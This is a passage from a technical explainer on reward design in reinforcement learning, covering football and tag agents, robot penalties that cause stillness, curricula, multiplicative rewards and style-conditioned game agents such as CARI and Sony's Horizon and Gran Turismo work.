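to the expected reward, which is positive when c is above t / (b + t). If b and t are equal, any pass with a better than even chance earns a net bonus. If t is four times b, the threshold rises to 80%. Neither setting takes account of whether the pass helps the team to score, so both favour a safe sideways pass over a risky one that could set up a goal. A designer can define the rewarded event more narrowly, as in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025), which rewards "effective" passes and makes the strength of that preference adjustable.

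Song and colleagues found it easier to choose an opponent that made passing useful. They used defensive reward terms to train a team that pressed the ball carrier hard, then trained a second team against it, which learned to pass well. They report that agents facing such opponents easily learn to pass even when the only rewards are for scoring and conceding. A player who keeps the ball under pressure will probably lose it, so passing becomes a better way to score, and the reward for goals favours the passes that help.

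The second team's behaviour depended on both its opponent and its starting policy, which already had basic skills. Song and colleagues still needed hand-written style terms to create the pressing team. But a flaw in those terms matters less in a practice opponent, as with the *Overcooked* partners that had random preferences.

Opponents can also teach agents a style the designer does not want. The simulator's built-in team often strayed offside, so Song and colleagues' agents learned to push all their players into the opposing half, win a free kick for offside, and charge at the goal. As long as that team was among the training opponents, the agents stuck to this plan whatever the reward terms. One version learned to keep two defenders back but lost to the built-in team, and the next abandoned defence and beat it again. Song and colleagues eventually removed the built-in team from the training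 pool. *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a pool of aggressive, balanced and defensive opponents, much like NCSOFT's.

Sheng and Paleja encouraged teamwork with a bonus that is not tied to a particular action. One model estimates the probability that a teammate will soon take the action expected to change the situation most. A second model estimates the same probability but also takes the agent's latest action as input. If the second estimate is higher, the agent receives the difference as a bonus.

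In the two *Overcooked* kitchens where the handoff bonus had lowered scores, this bonus raised them to 155.5 and 195.6. Sheng and Paleja also tried it in Google Research Football, with three attackers against three defenders and a goalkeeper. The agents received no reward for passing itself, but passes rose from 6.3% to 9.0% of the attackers' actions on the ball, and goals rose from one to seven in ten episodes. Ten episodes are too few to measure the gain precisely.

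## Robots that stand still: competing terms at equal weight

The wall bonus in *Roller Champions* was hundreds of times smaller than the reward for a goal, yet the agents gave up scoring to collect it. Robot designers face a similar problem with penalties. They usually want a robot to do its job and move gently, so they add a penalty for large movements. If neither aim seems more important, they may give the task reward and the penalty a weight of 1 each. Equal weights rarely give the two terms equal influence, and the robot may learn to stand still.

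### Why equal weights give unequal influence

A term's influence depends on its weight, the size of the quantity it measures and how often it applies. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) wanted several style bonuses to count about equally for a simulated running humanoid. They gave the bonuses for energy use, hip height and arm position a weight of 5 each, and the bonus for stride length a weight of 250.

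Some terms are also easy to satisfy before the robot has learned anything. In *Shape Your Body* (2026), simulated robots earn up to 2 points for matching a commanded speed and up to 1 for matching a commanded turning rate:

2 × exp(−(speed error)² / 0.25) + exp(−(turning error)² / 0.25)

Suppose the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second. A robot that stands still gets the full point for turning, because it matches the commanded turn rate of zero, and 2 × exp(−4) = 0.04 points for speed, a total of 1.04 out of a possible 3. If the commanded speed is 0.5 metres per second, standing still earns 1.74.

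The speed term also gives the robot little incentive to start moving. Moving at 0.1 metres per second instead of 0 adds only 0.04 to the reward, and a first step that risks a fall can easily reduce it by more. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) describes a robot with a similar speed reward that moved cautiously and never got across difficult terrain. The robot could not track its position, which ruled out the common remedy of a reward for reaching a position. Its designers instead added a bonus for any forward speed within a band around the commanded one.

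In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run, with extra rewards for staying upright, keeping its body at a height of 0.60 metres and holding its legs symmetrically. The robot maximised these extra rewards very quickly. When the researchers varied each reward's weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, high weights made the robot neglect running. The reward for staying upright hurt running the most, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

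The potential-based versions of the same terms were far less sensitive to their weights. They also affected posture less, as expected of terms that cancel out. With them, the robot ran at an average body height of 0.639 metres, compared with 0.596 under the direct reward.

### How a learner settles on stillness

Suppose a robot arm earns a task reward between 0 and 1 on every step, minus a penalty equal to the size of its action, which also lies between 0 and 1. Both terms have a weight of 1.

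| Behaviour | Task reward | Action size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsy early attempts | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Skilled movement | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.4** |

Skilled movement is the best policy, but an untrained arm moves clumsily at first. If halving its movement halves both its task reward and its penalty, its total rises from −0.4 to −0.2. Moving even less raises the total further, until the arm stops. The arm can avoid the penalty without any skill, but it needs a lot of practice to earn much task reward.

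With a penalty of weight w, clumsy attempts return 0.1 − 0.5w, skilled movement returns 0.8 − 0.4w, and standing still returns 0. When w is below 0.2, even clumsy attempts return more than standing still, so early experience favours moving. When w is between 0.2 and 2, skilled movement is the best policy but early experience favours stillness, so an arm that stops is an optimisation failure. When w is above 2, standing still is the best of these policies, which is a specification failure.

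### Learning the task before the penalty

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, studied this trap on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated movement problems. Their reward was

r = r_b + w_c r_c

where r_b is the task reward, between 0 and 1 per step, r_c is minus the average size of the motor commands, and w_c is the weight of that penalty. They trained some agents on the full reward from the start. The others followed a two-stage *curriculum*, which trains an agent on the task reward alone and adds the penalty once the agent has made enough progress.

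The table gives average scores per 1,000-step episode for TD3, a widely used algorithm for learning continuous movements. Each cell shows the score from training on the full reward throughout, followed by the score from the curriculum. All scores use a penalty weight of 1, whatever the weight during training.

| Task | Trained with w_c = 0 | Trained with w_c = 0.5 | Trained with w_c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
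| Finger spin | 191 / 14 | −80 / 501 | −80 / 561 |
| Walker run | −301 / −154 | −3 / 84 | −61 / 202 |
| Cheetah run | −348 / −155 | −77 / −169 | −77 / 92 |
| Ball-in-cup catch | 110 / 400 | 766 / 884 | 867 / 439 |

With a weight of 0, the second stage changes nothing, so the two methods are the same and the differences between them in that column show how much results vary by chance. These differences reach 290 points, with four runs per method. The gap of 641 points on finger spin at a weight of 1 is much larger than that, but the gaps on walker run and cheetah run are not.

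In finger spin, a robot finger has to keep a hinged object turning. The score of −80 suggests that the agents trained without the curriculum had stopped moving. TD3 adds random noise to every action to keep the agent exploring. The noise in this experiment had a standard deviation of 0.1, so its average size was about 0.08. Over 1,000 steps, the penalty for the noise alone comes to about 80 points.

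This was an optimisation failure. The agents trained with the curriculum scored 561 and the others scored −80 under the same reward, so the others had failed to find a much better policy.

The curriculum failed when an agent didn't get past the first stage. Freitag and colleagues switched stages once the agent's estimate of its own return had stayed above a threshold for 20,000 steps. One of the four ball-in-cup runs at a weight of 1 never met this condition, so it never trained with the penalty and had no reason to avoid large movements. This probably explains the curriculum's low average on that task.

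The newest version of this work addresses the problem by switching when the task reward stops improving, whatever its level. Freitag and colleagues compared this rule with other automatic rules and with switching at fixed times. The results were similar as long as the first stage was long enough, and even switching too early was better than using the full reward from the start. After the switch, they phased in the penalty over 200,000 steps, although phasing it in faster or all at once made little difference.

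The reward in this version is also (1 − w) × task reward + w × auxiliary reward, so w = 0.5 gives equal weights and w = 0.75 gives the auxiliary terms three times the weight of the task. At equal weights, the curriculum raised the average task reward on 12 Control Suite tasks from 0.419 to 0.594. On finger spin, the full score rose from 0.46 to 0.77 with TD3 and from 0.44 to 0.83 with SAC, another common algorithm. The lower score in each pair is what a motionless agent would get if the penalty term were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it does not mean that the agent had half learned the task.

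On four tasks in which a robot arm handles objects, with penalties for effort and jerky motion, the curriculum raised the success rate at w = 0.25 from 62.1% to 97.6%. At w = 0.75, success was close to zero with or without the curriculum. Agents trained with it learned the tasks in the first stage and lost the ability in the second, like the simulated pedestrians that stopped walking. This suggests that doing nothing earned more reward than completing the tasks at this weight, a problem that changing the order of training cannot fix.

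Freitag and colleagues describe such a reward for a mobile robot that must reach a goal while moving smoothly, keeping to a set speed and staying near a planned path. When they included the goal reward in the weighted sum, adding the auxiliary terms reduced the goal reward's value, and with SAC the robot could then do better by pursuing the auxiliary terms alone. They kept the goal reward at full value instead, and the curriculum raised the average success rate from 52.4% to 65.8%.

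### What the first stage contributes

To test why the curriculum worked in the 2024 experiments, Freitag and colleagues reset the agent's neural networks or deleted its stored experience at the start of the second stage. Resetting the networks greatly reduced performance on three Control Suite tasks. Deleting the stored experience had little effect. They concluded that the main benefit came from the networks' training in the first stage.

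Later experiments complicated that explanation. A revised version of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) reported that deleting the stored experience substantially harmed performance on the mobile robot. In the 2026 version, agents with reset networks soon recovered and ended at a similar level, though this was tested on only two tasks with two runs each. They probably recovered because the stored experience contains successful attempts from which a new network can relearn the task. If so, an agent can lose either its trained networks or its stored experience, as long as the other preserves enough of what it learned.

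Robotics researchers often phase in penalties in similar ways. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), all penalty weights rise steadily from zero during training, which makes the results less sensitive to the weights' exact final values. In *GeCCo* (2025), which trains a legged robot to place its feet at chosen points, some penalties start at zero and grow with the difficulty level. The level rises only when the robot completes at least ten stages in an episode. This avoids increasing the penalties before the robot is ready, which can happen with a fixed schedule.

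*Shape Your Body* combines rising penalties with a lower limit on the reward. If the sum of most of the terms is negative, the robot receives zero for them instead. In the robot arm example, this raises the reward for clumsy attempts from −0.4 to 0, so standing still is no longer better. However, the reward also no longer distinguishes between better and worse clumsy attempts.

### Multiplying the terms

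Another remedy is to multiply the terms, so a robot cannot make up for failing at one by doing well at another. Unity does this for three of its example creatures, Walker, Crawler and Worm. Each reward is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for moving at the target speed and one for facing the goal. Unity explains that a product encourages the agent to maximise all the rewards "instead of the easiest rewards".

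The table compares a sum and a product for three invented behaviours.

| Behaviour | Speed score | Direction score | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand facing the goal | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Stumble forward | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| Walk well | 0.9 | 0.9 | **1.8** | **0.81** |

Walking well earns the most reward whether the terms are added or multiplied. Adding them means that a creature standing still and facing the goal loses reward when it first tries to walk, whereas multiplying them means that even a stumbling attempt increases its reward.

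The product also increases more when the weaker score improves. If speed is 0.2 and direction is 0.9, raising speed by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product, while raising direction by 0.1 adds only 0.02. A sum would increase by 0.1 in either case.

The drawback of multiplying the terms is that if one is zero, the others have no effect on the reward. A creature with a speed score of exactly 0 earns nothing for turning towards the goal, so it cannot learn to face the right way first. One solution is to give the speed score a minimum, for instance by replacing a score of v with 0.1 + 0.9v. Standing and facing the goal then earns 0.1, and stumbling forward still earns more, at 0.28 × 0.7 ≈ 0.20.

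With many terms, the product can become tiny even without a zero. Ten scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, and ten scores of 0.5 to less than 0.001. Ordinary weights also don't change the ranking of policies, because doubling one factor doubles the whole reward. To make direction matter less, a designer would have to raise its score to a power below 1. For example, a direction score of 0.5 raised to the power 0.2 becomes 0.87.

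Negative terms can also reward a robot for breaking a safety limit. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) examines a method that multiplies a robot's whole reward by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the robot violates a safety limit. Suppose the robot earns 0.2 for its task and loses 0.5 for using too much power, for a total of −0.3. If a violation reduces the factor to 0.1, the total rises to −0.03. The paper replaces every penalty with a bounded bonus for good behaviour, so that no term is negative and a violation can never raise the reward.

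Unity publishes benchmark scores for its three creatures but doesn't compare them with scores from a summed reward, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A third remedy sets a minimum level of task performance and keeps the terms separate.

### When the terms push in opposite directions

Munn and colleagues kept the reward as a sum of terms and tried to remove the conflict between those terms from the learning updates. A policy-gradient learner can calculate a separate gradient for each term, which is the direction to change the policy's parameters to earn more of that term. Two terms conflict when their gradients point more than 90 degrees apart.

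For a policy with two parameters, suppose the task gradient is (1, 0) and the gradient of a movement penalty is (−2, 1). Their sum is (−1, 1), so the update makes the agent worse at the task. The method removes the part of the penalty's gradient that opposes the task, which leaves (0, 1). The new sum is (1, 1), so the agent gets better at the task but incurs a somewhat larger penalty.

Munn and colleagues compared this method with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, on 13 simulated robot tasks. It improved on PPO by 4.6% on average, and by more on tasks with more conflict between reward terms. A quadcopter task averaged 0.15 conflicting pairs of terms and showed a 1% improvement, while a tracking task for a two-legged robot averaged 31 pairs and showed a 34% improvement.

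When the style bonuses were added to the running humanoid in many combinations, PPO tended to settle on a policy that satisfied only one term, even though the bonuses had roughly equal value. The new method scored 79.7% higher on average. When it treated style terms as equal to the task instead of giving the task priority, the improvement fell to 30.5%. On a throwing task, removing the priority turned a gain of 2.6% into a loss of 65%.

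The method protects the task gradient, so it doesn't help when that gradient is zero. This happens when a motionless robot earns no task reward and small movements don't change that, so the penalty still keeps the robot where it is. The extra calculations also made training up to 54% slower.

The method in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) adjusts the weights continually during training. The main reward counts for more when a simulated four-legged robot is steady, and the penalty for rolling counts for more when its body rolls too far. The method was one of three in the comparison that broke the limits fewer than three times in over 25,000 steps, and it earned the highest main reward of the three.

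### A game of tag with eight rewards

*Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Tag*, an independent developer's project, tests whether adding more reward terms produces better agents. A seeker chases a slightly faster hider around a square arena for up to 200 steps. If the seeker catches the hider, the seeker gains 10 points and the hider loses 10. If the hider survives, it gains 6. The developer wrote eight sets of additional rewards, ranging from none to every term at once, and trained agents on each with PPO and SAC, using three random seeds.

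In the reward set that includes every term, the weights are a poor measure of each term's influence. The table shows the undiscounted reward a hider could collect over a full game.

| Behaviour | Weight | Total over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Staying half the arena's width from the seeker | 0.1 | 20 |
| Touching a wall throughout | −0.02 | −4 |
| Surviving each step | 0.01 | 2 |
| Visiting every part of the arena | 0.05 | 1.8 |
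| Moving throughout | 0.005 | 1 |

The distance term can be worth more than three times the reward for surviving. The developer added the wall penalty to stop hiders from camping in corners, but in an arena 30 units wide, a hider can offset the full penalty by staying three units further from the seeker.

The developer then played every seeker against every hider, with 20 games per pairing. The strongest seeker won 64% of its games. It used SAC, a time penalty that grew during the game, and a few other reward terms. The PPO seeker trained with every term won 60%. Each seeker played only 320 games, so chance could explain the difference, but the extra terms gave no clear advantage. The developer suggests that some of them conflicted, since the bonus for visiting new areas can lead the two players away from each other.

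The learning algorithm made a much larger difference, especially for hiders. Hiders trained with SAC survived 65–87% of their games, compared with 7–45% for PPO. The best and worst hiders were both trained without additional rewards, the best with SAC and the worst with PPO.

The PPO hider had learned to stay in a corner. Its training partner caught it in only about a fifth of games, so training put little pressure on it to change. Against the full range of seekers, it survived 7% of the time. The SAC hider survived 87% of the time, so the reward could produce good evasion without additional terms.

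SAC gives agents a bonus for acting unpredictably, and the developer at first thought this bonus had produced the better hiders. In a follow-up experiment, the bonus faded almost to nothing in the first tenth of training, so its main benefit seems to have been early exploration. SAC also reuses old experience, whereas PPO mostly learns from new games. Both trained for the same 5 million steps, and PPO might have closed some of the gap with more training.

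## Horizon Forbidden West and Gran Turismo: choosing the style after training

The developer of the tag game trained new agents for each of the eight sets of rewards, and NCSOFT needed a separate network for each fighting style. A designer who wants a slightly less aggressive fighter has to change a reward weight and train again. The alternative is to train one agent on many reward weights and give it the current weights as input. The designer can then choose the style after training by changing that input.

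In the corridor where the guard stays down after one blow, the best policy is to walk straight out if the bonus is below 0.729 and to strike first if it is above. An agent trained only with a bonus of 1 learns only to strike first. If the training program instead draws a new bonus between 0 and 1 for each episode and shows it to the agent, the agent can learn both policies and when to use each.

The agent has to observe the number. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an agent that can't observe it earns the same average reward over many episodes as it would with the bonus fixed at its average of 0.5. Its best policy would then be to ignore the guard every time.

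### Seven weights in a turn-based shooter

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble used this method at Ubisoft to train an agent called CARI, which they first presented in 2021 and described again in *Configurable Agent With Reward As Input* (2022). They wanted to test games with many kinds of simulated player during development, before any data on human players exists. In their test game, three heroes fight five enemies for at most ten turns. Seven weights set the rewards for winning, stabbing an enemy, shooting an enemy, hitting cover by mistake, blocking with a shield, taking damage and keeping the heroes apart. Before each training game, the program drew each weight at random from a fixed range and added all seven to the agent's input.

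For comparison, the researchers trained seven ordinary agents, each with fixed weights for one style. Each agent took 15 hours to train, for a total of 105 hours, while CARI took 15 hours for all the styles. The table gives win rates over 500 games per style.

| Style | Separate agent | CARI |
|---|---|---|
| Win, with no preferred style | 89% | 92% |
| Inflict damage | 75% | 82% |
| Avoid damage | 61% | 88% |
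| Keep the heroes together | 44% | 72% |
| Spread the heroes out | 26% | 41% |
| Prefer the rifle | 77% | 67% |
| Prefer the knife | 53% | 45% |

CARI won more often in five of the seven styles, but some of the improvement came from following the style less strictly. When the weights favoured keeping the heroes together, the separate agent kept them 3.0 squares apart on average, while CARI kept them 4.8 apart. In the damage-avoiding style, CARI won more often and lost less health. The comparison used one trained agent per style, so luck in training could explain some of the differences.

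The separate agent that spread its heroes out drew 48% of its games. It earned its spacing bonus at the end of every turn, so winning early reduced its total bonus, as scoring did in *Roller Champions*. CARI drew 39% of its games in this style. Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues suggest that CARI drew less often because it had learned the value of winning from other training games.

They also ran 20,000 games with random weights and no further training. CARI's behaviour changed gradually with each weight they examined, even slightly beyond the ranges it had trained on.

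### Eighteen weights in a commercial game

Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, applied the method to two of Sony's large commercial games. In *Horizon Forbidden West*, the heroine Aloy fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and six ranged weapons. Some of her ammunition can set a machine on fire, freeze it or stun it. The agent's reward is the usual weighted sum, with the weights written as θ:

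r = r_task + Σ θᵢ r_styleᵢ

The task reward stays fixed. It mainly rewards damage to the enemy and heavily penalises dying. Each of the 18 style terms rewards something more specific, such as damage with one weapon, damage to a burning machine or the removal of a machine's parts. A positive weight θᵢ encourages a style and a negative one discourages it.

The ranges of these weights differ widely. The weight for the Skykiller, an explosive spike thrower that the agent favours anyway, goes up to 0.3, while the weight for the Icestorm Boltblaster, which the agent hardly uses without a bonus, goes up to 30.

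The training program draws the weights at the start of each episode and then keeps them fixed. In 87% of episodes, it picks one style, draws that style's weight from its range and sets the other 17 to zero. In 3%, it sets all 18 weights to zero, and in the remaining 10% it draws all 18 independently.

Drawing all the weights independently in every episode, as CARI's program did, made the agent much worse. Aloy can't deal most of her damage with six weapons at once, so many of the bonuses conflict and the agent gets little guidance. The agent would also almost never practise one style alone. If a weight counts as "off" when it falls in the tenth of its range nearest zero, 17 particular weights would all be off in about one episode in 10¹⁷. However, the agents were tested on only one style at a time, which favoured those trained that way.

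Training a style at one fixed strength also gave worse results than varying the strength, even though the tests used that fixed strength. Capobianco and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of situations that varying the strength produces.

### Reusing one arrow for five lessons

The agent stores its experience and learns from each step under several sets of reward weights. Suppose Aloy shoots a fire arrow in an episode that rewards fire damage. The stored record contains the situation, the action and the result. When the program retrieves this record, it draws four new sets of weights and calculates what the same arrow would have earned under each. It then trains the agent on the original and the four new versions. Under weights that favour the spear, the arrow earns only the task reward.

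This relabelling is valid because the weights affect only the reward. The arrow would have done the same damage whatever style the designer had requested. The method requires a learning algorithm that can reuse old experience. Sony's researchers used variants of SAC, the algorithm that produced the best hiders in the game of tag.

Relabelling made a large difference against two of the hardest machines. Without it, the agent won fewer fights and followed the requested style less closely. Relabelling each record with one new set of weights was better than not relabelling, but using four sets gave a higher win rate. Each additional set slows training, and the researchers found four a good compromise.

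### What each style costs

Capobianco and colleagues trained five agents from different random seeds, for about three days each. They tested 20 styles, which were the 18 in the reward, a default with all weights at zero, and one that discouraged the Skykiller. They set the weight of each requested style to about 95% of its maximum. Each agent fought ten times for every combination of style, machine and location, and with 19 machines and three locations, the five agents fought 57,000 times in total.

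The default agent won 99.8% of its fights. It still won 97% when the weights discouraged its favourite weapon. Melee (fighting with the spear) had the lowest win rate, at 83%.

The researchers used a style score between 0 and 1 to measure how well the agent followed a request. For most styles, the score is the share of damage Aloy deals in the requested way. For part removal, it is the share of relevant parts she removes.

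Plotting win rate against style score gives an estimate of the trade-off curve, along which task performance falls as the style score rises. It is only an estimate because training may have missed better policies.

In such a plot for melee, the win rate falls from nearly 100% to 40% as the weight rises. In the main results it is 83%, even though the melee weight was already near its maximum. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the plot covers harder opponents, although the researchers do not specify which machines it includes. The 83% is an average over all 19 machines, many of them weak. If the agent won every melee fight against 14 of them, it could average 83% while winning only about 35% of its fights against the other five. The researchers do report that melee is less effective against the tougher machines.

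### One agent against five specialists

An agent that learns 18 styles might be worse at each than an agent that learns only one. To check, the researchers trained single-style agents for five styles that the general agent had difficulty with.

| Style | Style score, general agent | Style score, specialist | Win rate, general agent | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
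| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The specialists were slightly better at the first three styles, but the general agent was better at removing canisters on both measures. The canister specialist had probably missed a policy that would have earned it more reward, which is an optimisation failure. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles helps an agent to explore and to learn useful features of the game.

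Shock is harder to judge. The agent earns most of the shock bonus by damaging stunned machines. The specialist dealt a larger share of its damage this way than the general agent did, but it won only 71% of its fights, compared with the general agent's 99%. The choice between them depends on how much the designer values the style.

### Removing parts with explosives

The bonus for removing parts had an unintended result because it counted parts that Aloy destroyed as well as parts she detached. The agent learned to use the Skykiller's explosives, which often remove several parts at once. It removed more than twice as many parts as in other styles, but the researchers call the method crude. A designer who wants careful shooting would have to reward only parts that come off intact.

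The same bonus may have caused some stalling. The agent never lost to the weakest machine, the Burrower, but it ran out of time in 5% of those fights. The researchers think the agent kept chasing the Burrower in search of a perfect shot, because removing a part earned far more reward than the damage needed to destroy such a weak machine.

### Changing the request during a fight

A user can change the weights in the middle of a fight, even though they stay fixed during each training episode. When asked to change weapons, the agent switched within 3.5 decisions on average, or about 0.7 seconds.

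The agent could also follow some pairs of requests that it had almost never practised. The researchers made 16 pairs, each combining a weapon or trap with a type of ammunition it could use. The requested weapon or trap did the most damage in 15 of them, and the requested type of ammunition did in 12.

It also generalised well to single machines it had not trained against, winning 88% to 95% of those fights. It did much worse against two strong machines at once, winning 23% of fights against a pair of Thunderjaws, compared with 75% against one.

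### Delaying a pit stop in Gran Turismo

In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, the weights let a user trade speed for tyre life or fuel. Capobianco and colleagues tested this on one track with one type of car, after speeding up tyre wear or fuel use. The most economical driving delayed the next pit stop by as much as 60% and added 2 to 3 seconds to each lap.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the race. Suppose tyres last 10 laps at full speed and 16 laps with the most careful driving. In a 16-lap race, the fast car has to stop once and the careful car doesn't have to stop. Careful driving adds between 32 and 48 seconds over the race, so it is worthwhile only if a pit stop takes longer than that. In a 12-lap race, the tyres have to last only 20% longer than they do at full speed, and a lower weight might be enough.

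A negative weight on the tyre-wear penalty rewards the agent for wearing out its tyres. The agent responded by drifting, or deliberately sliding through corners.

The researchers controlled aggressiveness differently, by letting the user choose how much room the car should leave, up to 2 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. The agent incurs a penalty when it comes closer than that to another car. For instance, if the sideways margin is 0.75 metres and the gap is 0.5 metres, the sideways part of the penalty is 0.25. With smaller sideways margins, the agents won more races but had more collisions.

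### A balanced policy that no weight selects

A designer might expect a weight to work like a dial, with every point on the trade-off curve available at some setting. A weighted sum does not guarantee this. Suppose that an agent can learn only three policies, with these scores for task and style:

- all task: (1, 0)
- balanced: (0.45, 0.45)
- all style: (0, 1)

All three are on the trade-off curve, because in any pair, each scores higher than the other on one of the two measures. With a style weight of θ, their total scores are 1, 0.45 × (1 + θ) and θ.

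| Policy | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All task | **1.00** | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| All style | 0.50 | **1.00** | **2.00** |

The balanced policy beats "all task" only when θ is above 1.22, and it beats "all style" only when θ is below 0.82. No value of θ meets both conditions, so the best policy jumps from all task to all style as the designer raises the weight past 1.

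A better balanced policy that scored 0.6 on both measures would avoid this problem, because it would be the best choice for any θ between 0.67 and 1.5. The corridor with the guard who gets up again is a borderline case, because striking once and then leaving can at most tie with the other two policies, and only when the bonus is exactly 0.729.

The gradual changes that both research teams report do not rule out such jumps. If the best policy switched abruptly to the spear at a different weight for each machine, the average over many machines would still change smoothly.

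### When mixing policies helps

An agent can balance task and style by tossing a coin before each episode to choose between the "all task" and "all style" policies. It then averages 0.5 on both measures, which is better than the balanced policy's 0.45. More generally, for any policy that no weights select, some mixture of policies that weights can select does at least as well on average.

Mixing is enough when only the long-run average matters. A studio that wants a varied set of opponents could prefer it. But a player who asks for a moderately aggressive partner would get an extremely aggressive one in half the games and a completely passive one in the other half. If the behaviour has to be balanced in every episode, the designer needs a reward that is not a weighted sum.

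One option is to score each episode by the lower of its two results. The balanced policy then gets 0.45, and the extreme policies get 0. The coin toss also gets 0, because one of the two results is 0 in every episode. If the designer instead averaged each result over many episodes and then took the lower average, the coin toss would get 0.5 and again score highest.

This kind of reward can be harder to learn from because it depends on the totals for the whole episode. The agent needs to keep track of both totals as it plays, and it may receive no reward until the end.

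Another option is to reward the agent for hitting a target. Capobianco and colleagues did this with a simulated humanoid that walks with a requested step length between 0.3 and 0.65 metres. If the target is 0.45 metres, a step of that length earns the largest bonus, and longer or shorter steps earn less. A bonus that grew with step length could instead push the humanoid towards the longest steps it can manage. The humanoid also learned three arm poses. After about 1,000 rounds of training, it matched the requested pose and step length in about 95% of tests.

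### Turning football instructions into settings

A user may not know which weights produce a particular style. *UBCL* (2025) criticises CARI on this point because CARI's weights are not linked to data on human players, which makes a specific person's style hard to reproduce. CARI's developers, Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, had already presented an agent that takes summary statistics of how someone plays and imitates that style, even on levels it has not seen, in *Automated Play-Testing through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (2022).

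*Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, by researchers at the Chinese games company Tencent and two universities, lets the user describe a style in ordinary language for a five-a-side match in the Google Research Football simulator. One network learns to play with many combinations of settings for ten behaviours, including scoring, passing, spacing and shooting. A separate translator turns an instruction such as "defend deep and counter-attack" into values for these settings.

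The football agent never receives the instruction itself, so the researchers needed only rewards for the individual behaviours, not one for whether a team had carried out a counter-attack properly.

During training, the program favoured settings under which the agent's actions had become less random, on the assumption that those settings were producing distinct styles. Agents trained this way reached an Elo rating of 1,142, compared with 1,029 for agents whose settings were drawn uniformly at random. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 66% for the higher-rated agents in a match between the two.

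To see what individual settings did, the researchers set one at a time to 0 or 1 and kept the other adjustable settings at 0.5. The table gives win rates over 1,000 matches per setting against opponents with random styles.

| Setting | Win rate at 0 | Win rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring goals | 34% | 59% |
| Preventing goals | 22% | 54% |
| Passing | 50% | 47% |
| Spacing, from close to wide | 50% | 33% |
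| Formation, from deep to forward | 28% | 31% |

The team conceded 10.9 goals per match with no weight on preventing goals and 1.0 at full weight. Teams did poorly at both extremes of the formation setting, while those with the middle value won about half their matches in most of the other tests. Because the formation setting specifies a target formation, a user can ask for the middle value directly.

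The settings also affected behaviours that other settings controlled. Raising the passing setting from 0 to 1 increased passes from 131 to 150 per match. Keeping the players close together produced 163 passes without any change to the passing setting, because short passes are easier.

The researchers trained the translator on 8,600 instructions describing six tactics. One language model assigned settings to each instruction, a second checked them, and human experts reviewed a sample. The translator uses a small language model and takes about 0.09 seconds per instruction. Its average error was 0.67, compared with 0.75 to 0.99 for three earlier methods. These errors are probably sums over several settings, since always guessing 0.5 for a setting that runs from 0 to 1 would give an error of at most 0.5. Using a language model six times as large reduced the error only to 0.63 and took about eight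 times as long.

In matches, the six tactics produced recognisably different play. "Tiki-taka", a style built on short passes, had the most possession and the most attempted passes. "Park the bus", which packs the defence, led to many draws. "All-out attack" won fewer matches than a more measured attack because it conceded more goals.

The researchers also had three general language models from 2024 choose the settings. Their own translator followed the requested tactics more closely but won fewer matches than most of them. The lower win rate is not necessarily a fault, because a user who asks for "park the bus" is asking for a defensive style that often ends in a draw.

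## How the weights are chosen

Most designers choose reward weights by trial and error. Others have a program search for them, or set a minimum level of task performance and let the training program adjust the weight to meet it. Designers can also put off the choice by training an agent that takes the weights as input, but someone still has to decide which values to train on.

### Trial and error

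Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 people who had recently designed a reward function, and 22 had refined it by trial and error. They studied the results of this approach in Hungry-Thirsty, a small game played on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. Eating relieves hunger for one step and works only if the agent isn't thirsty. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again.

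A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The task reward is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone, yet 97% of participants shaped it. Of the 30, 16 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water.

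One participant chose rewards of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. The table gives the approximate reward per step under two policies, assuming an agent that keeps drinking never gets thirsty.

| Policy | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the food, eat until thirsty, return to drink | **0.62** | 0.39 |
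| Stay at the water and keep drinking | 0.50 | **0.50** |

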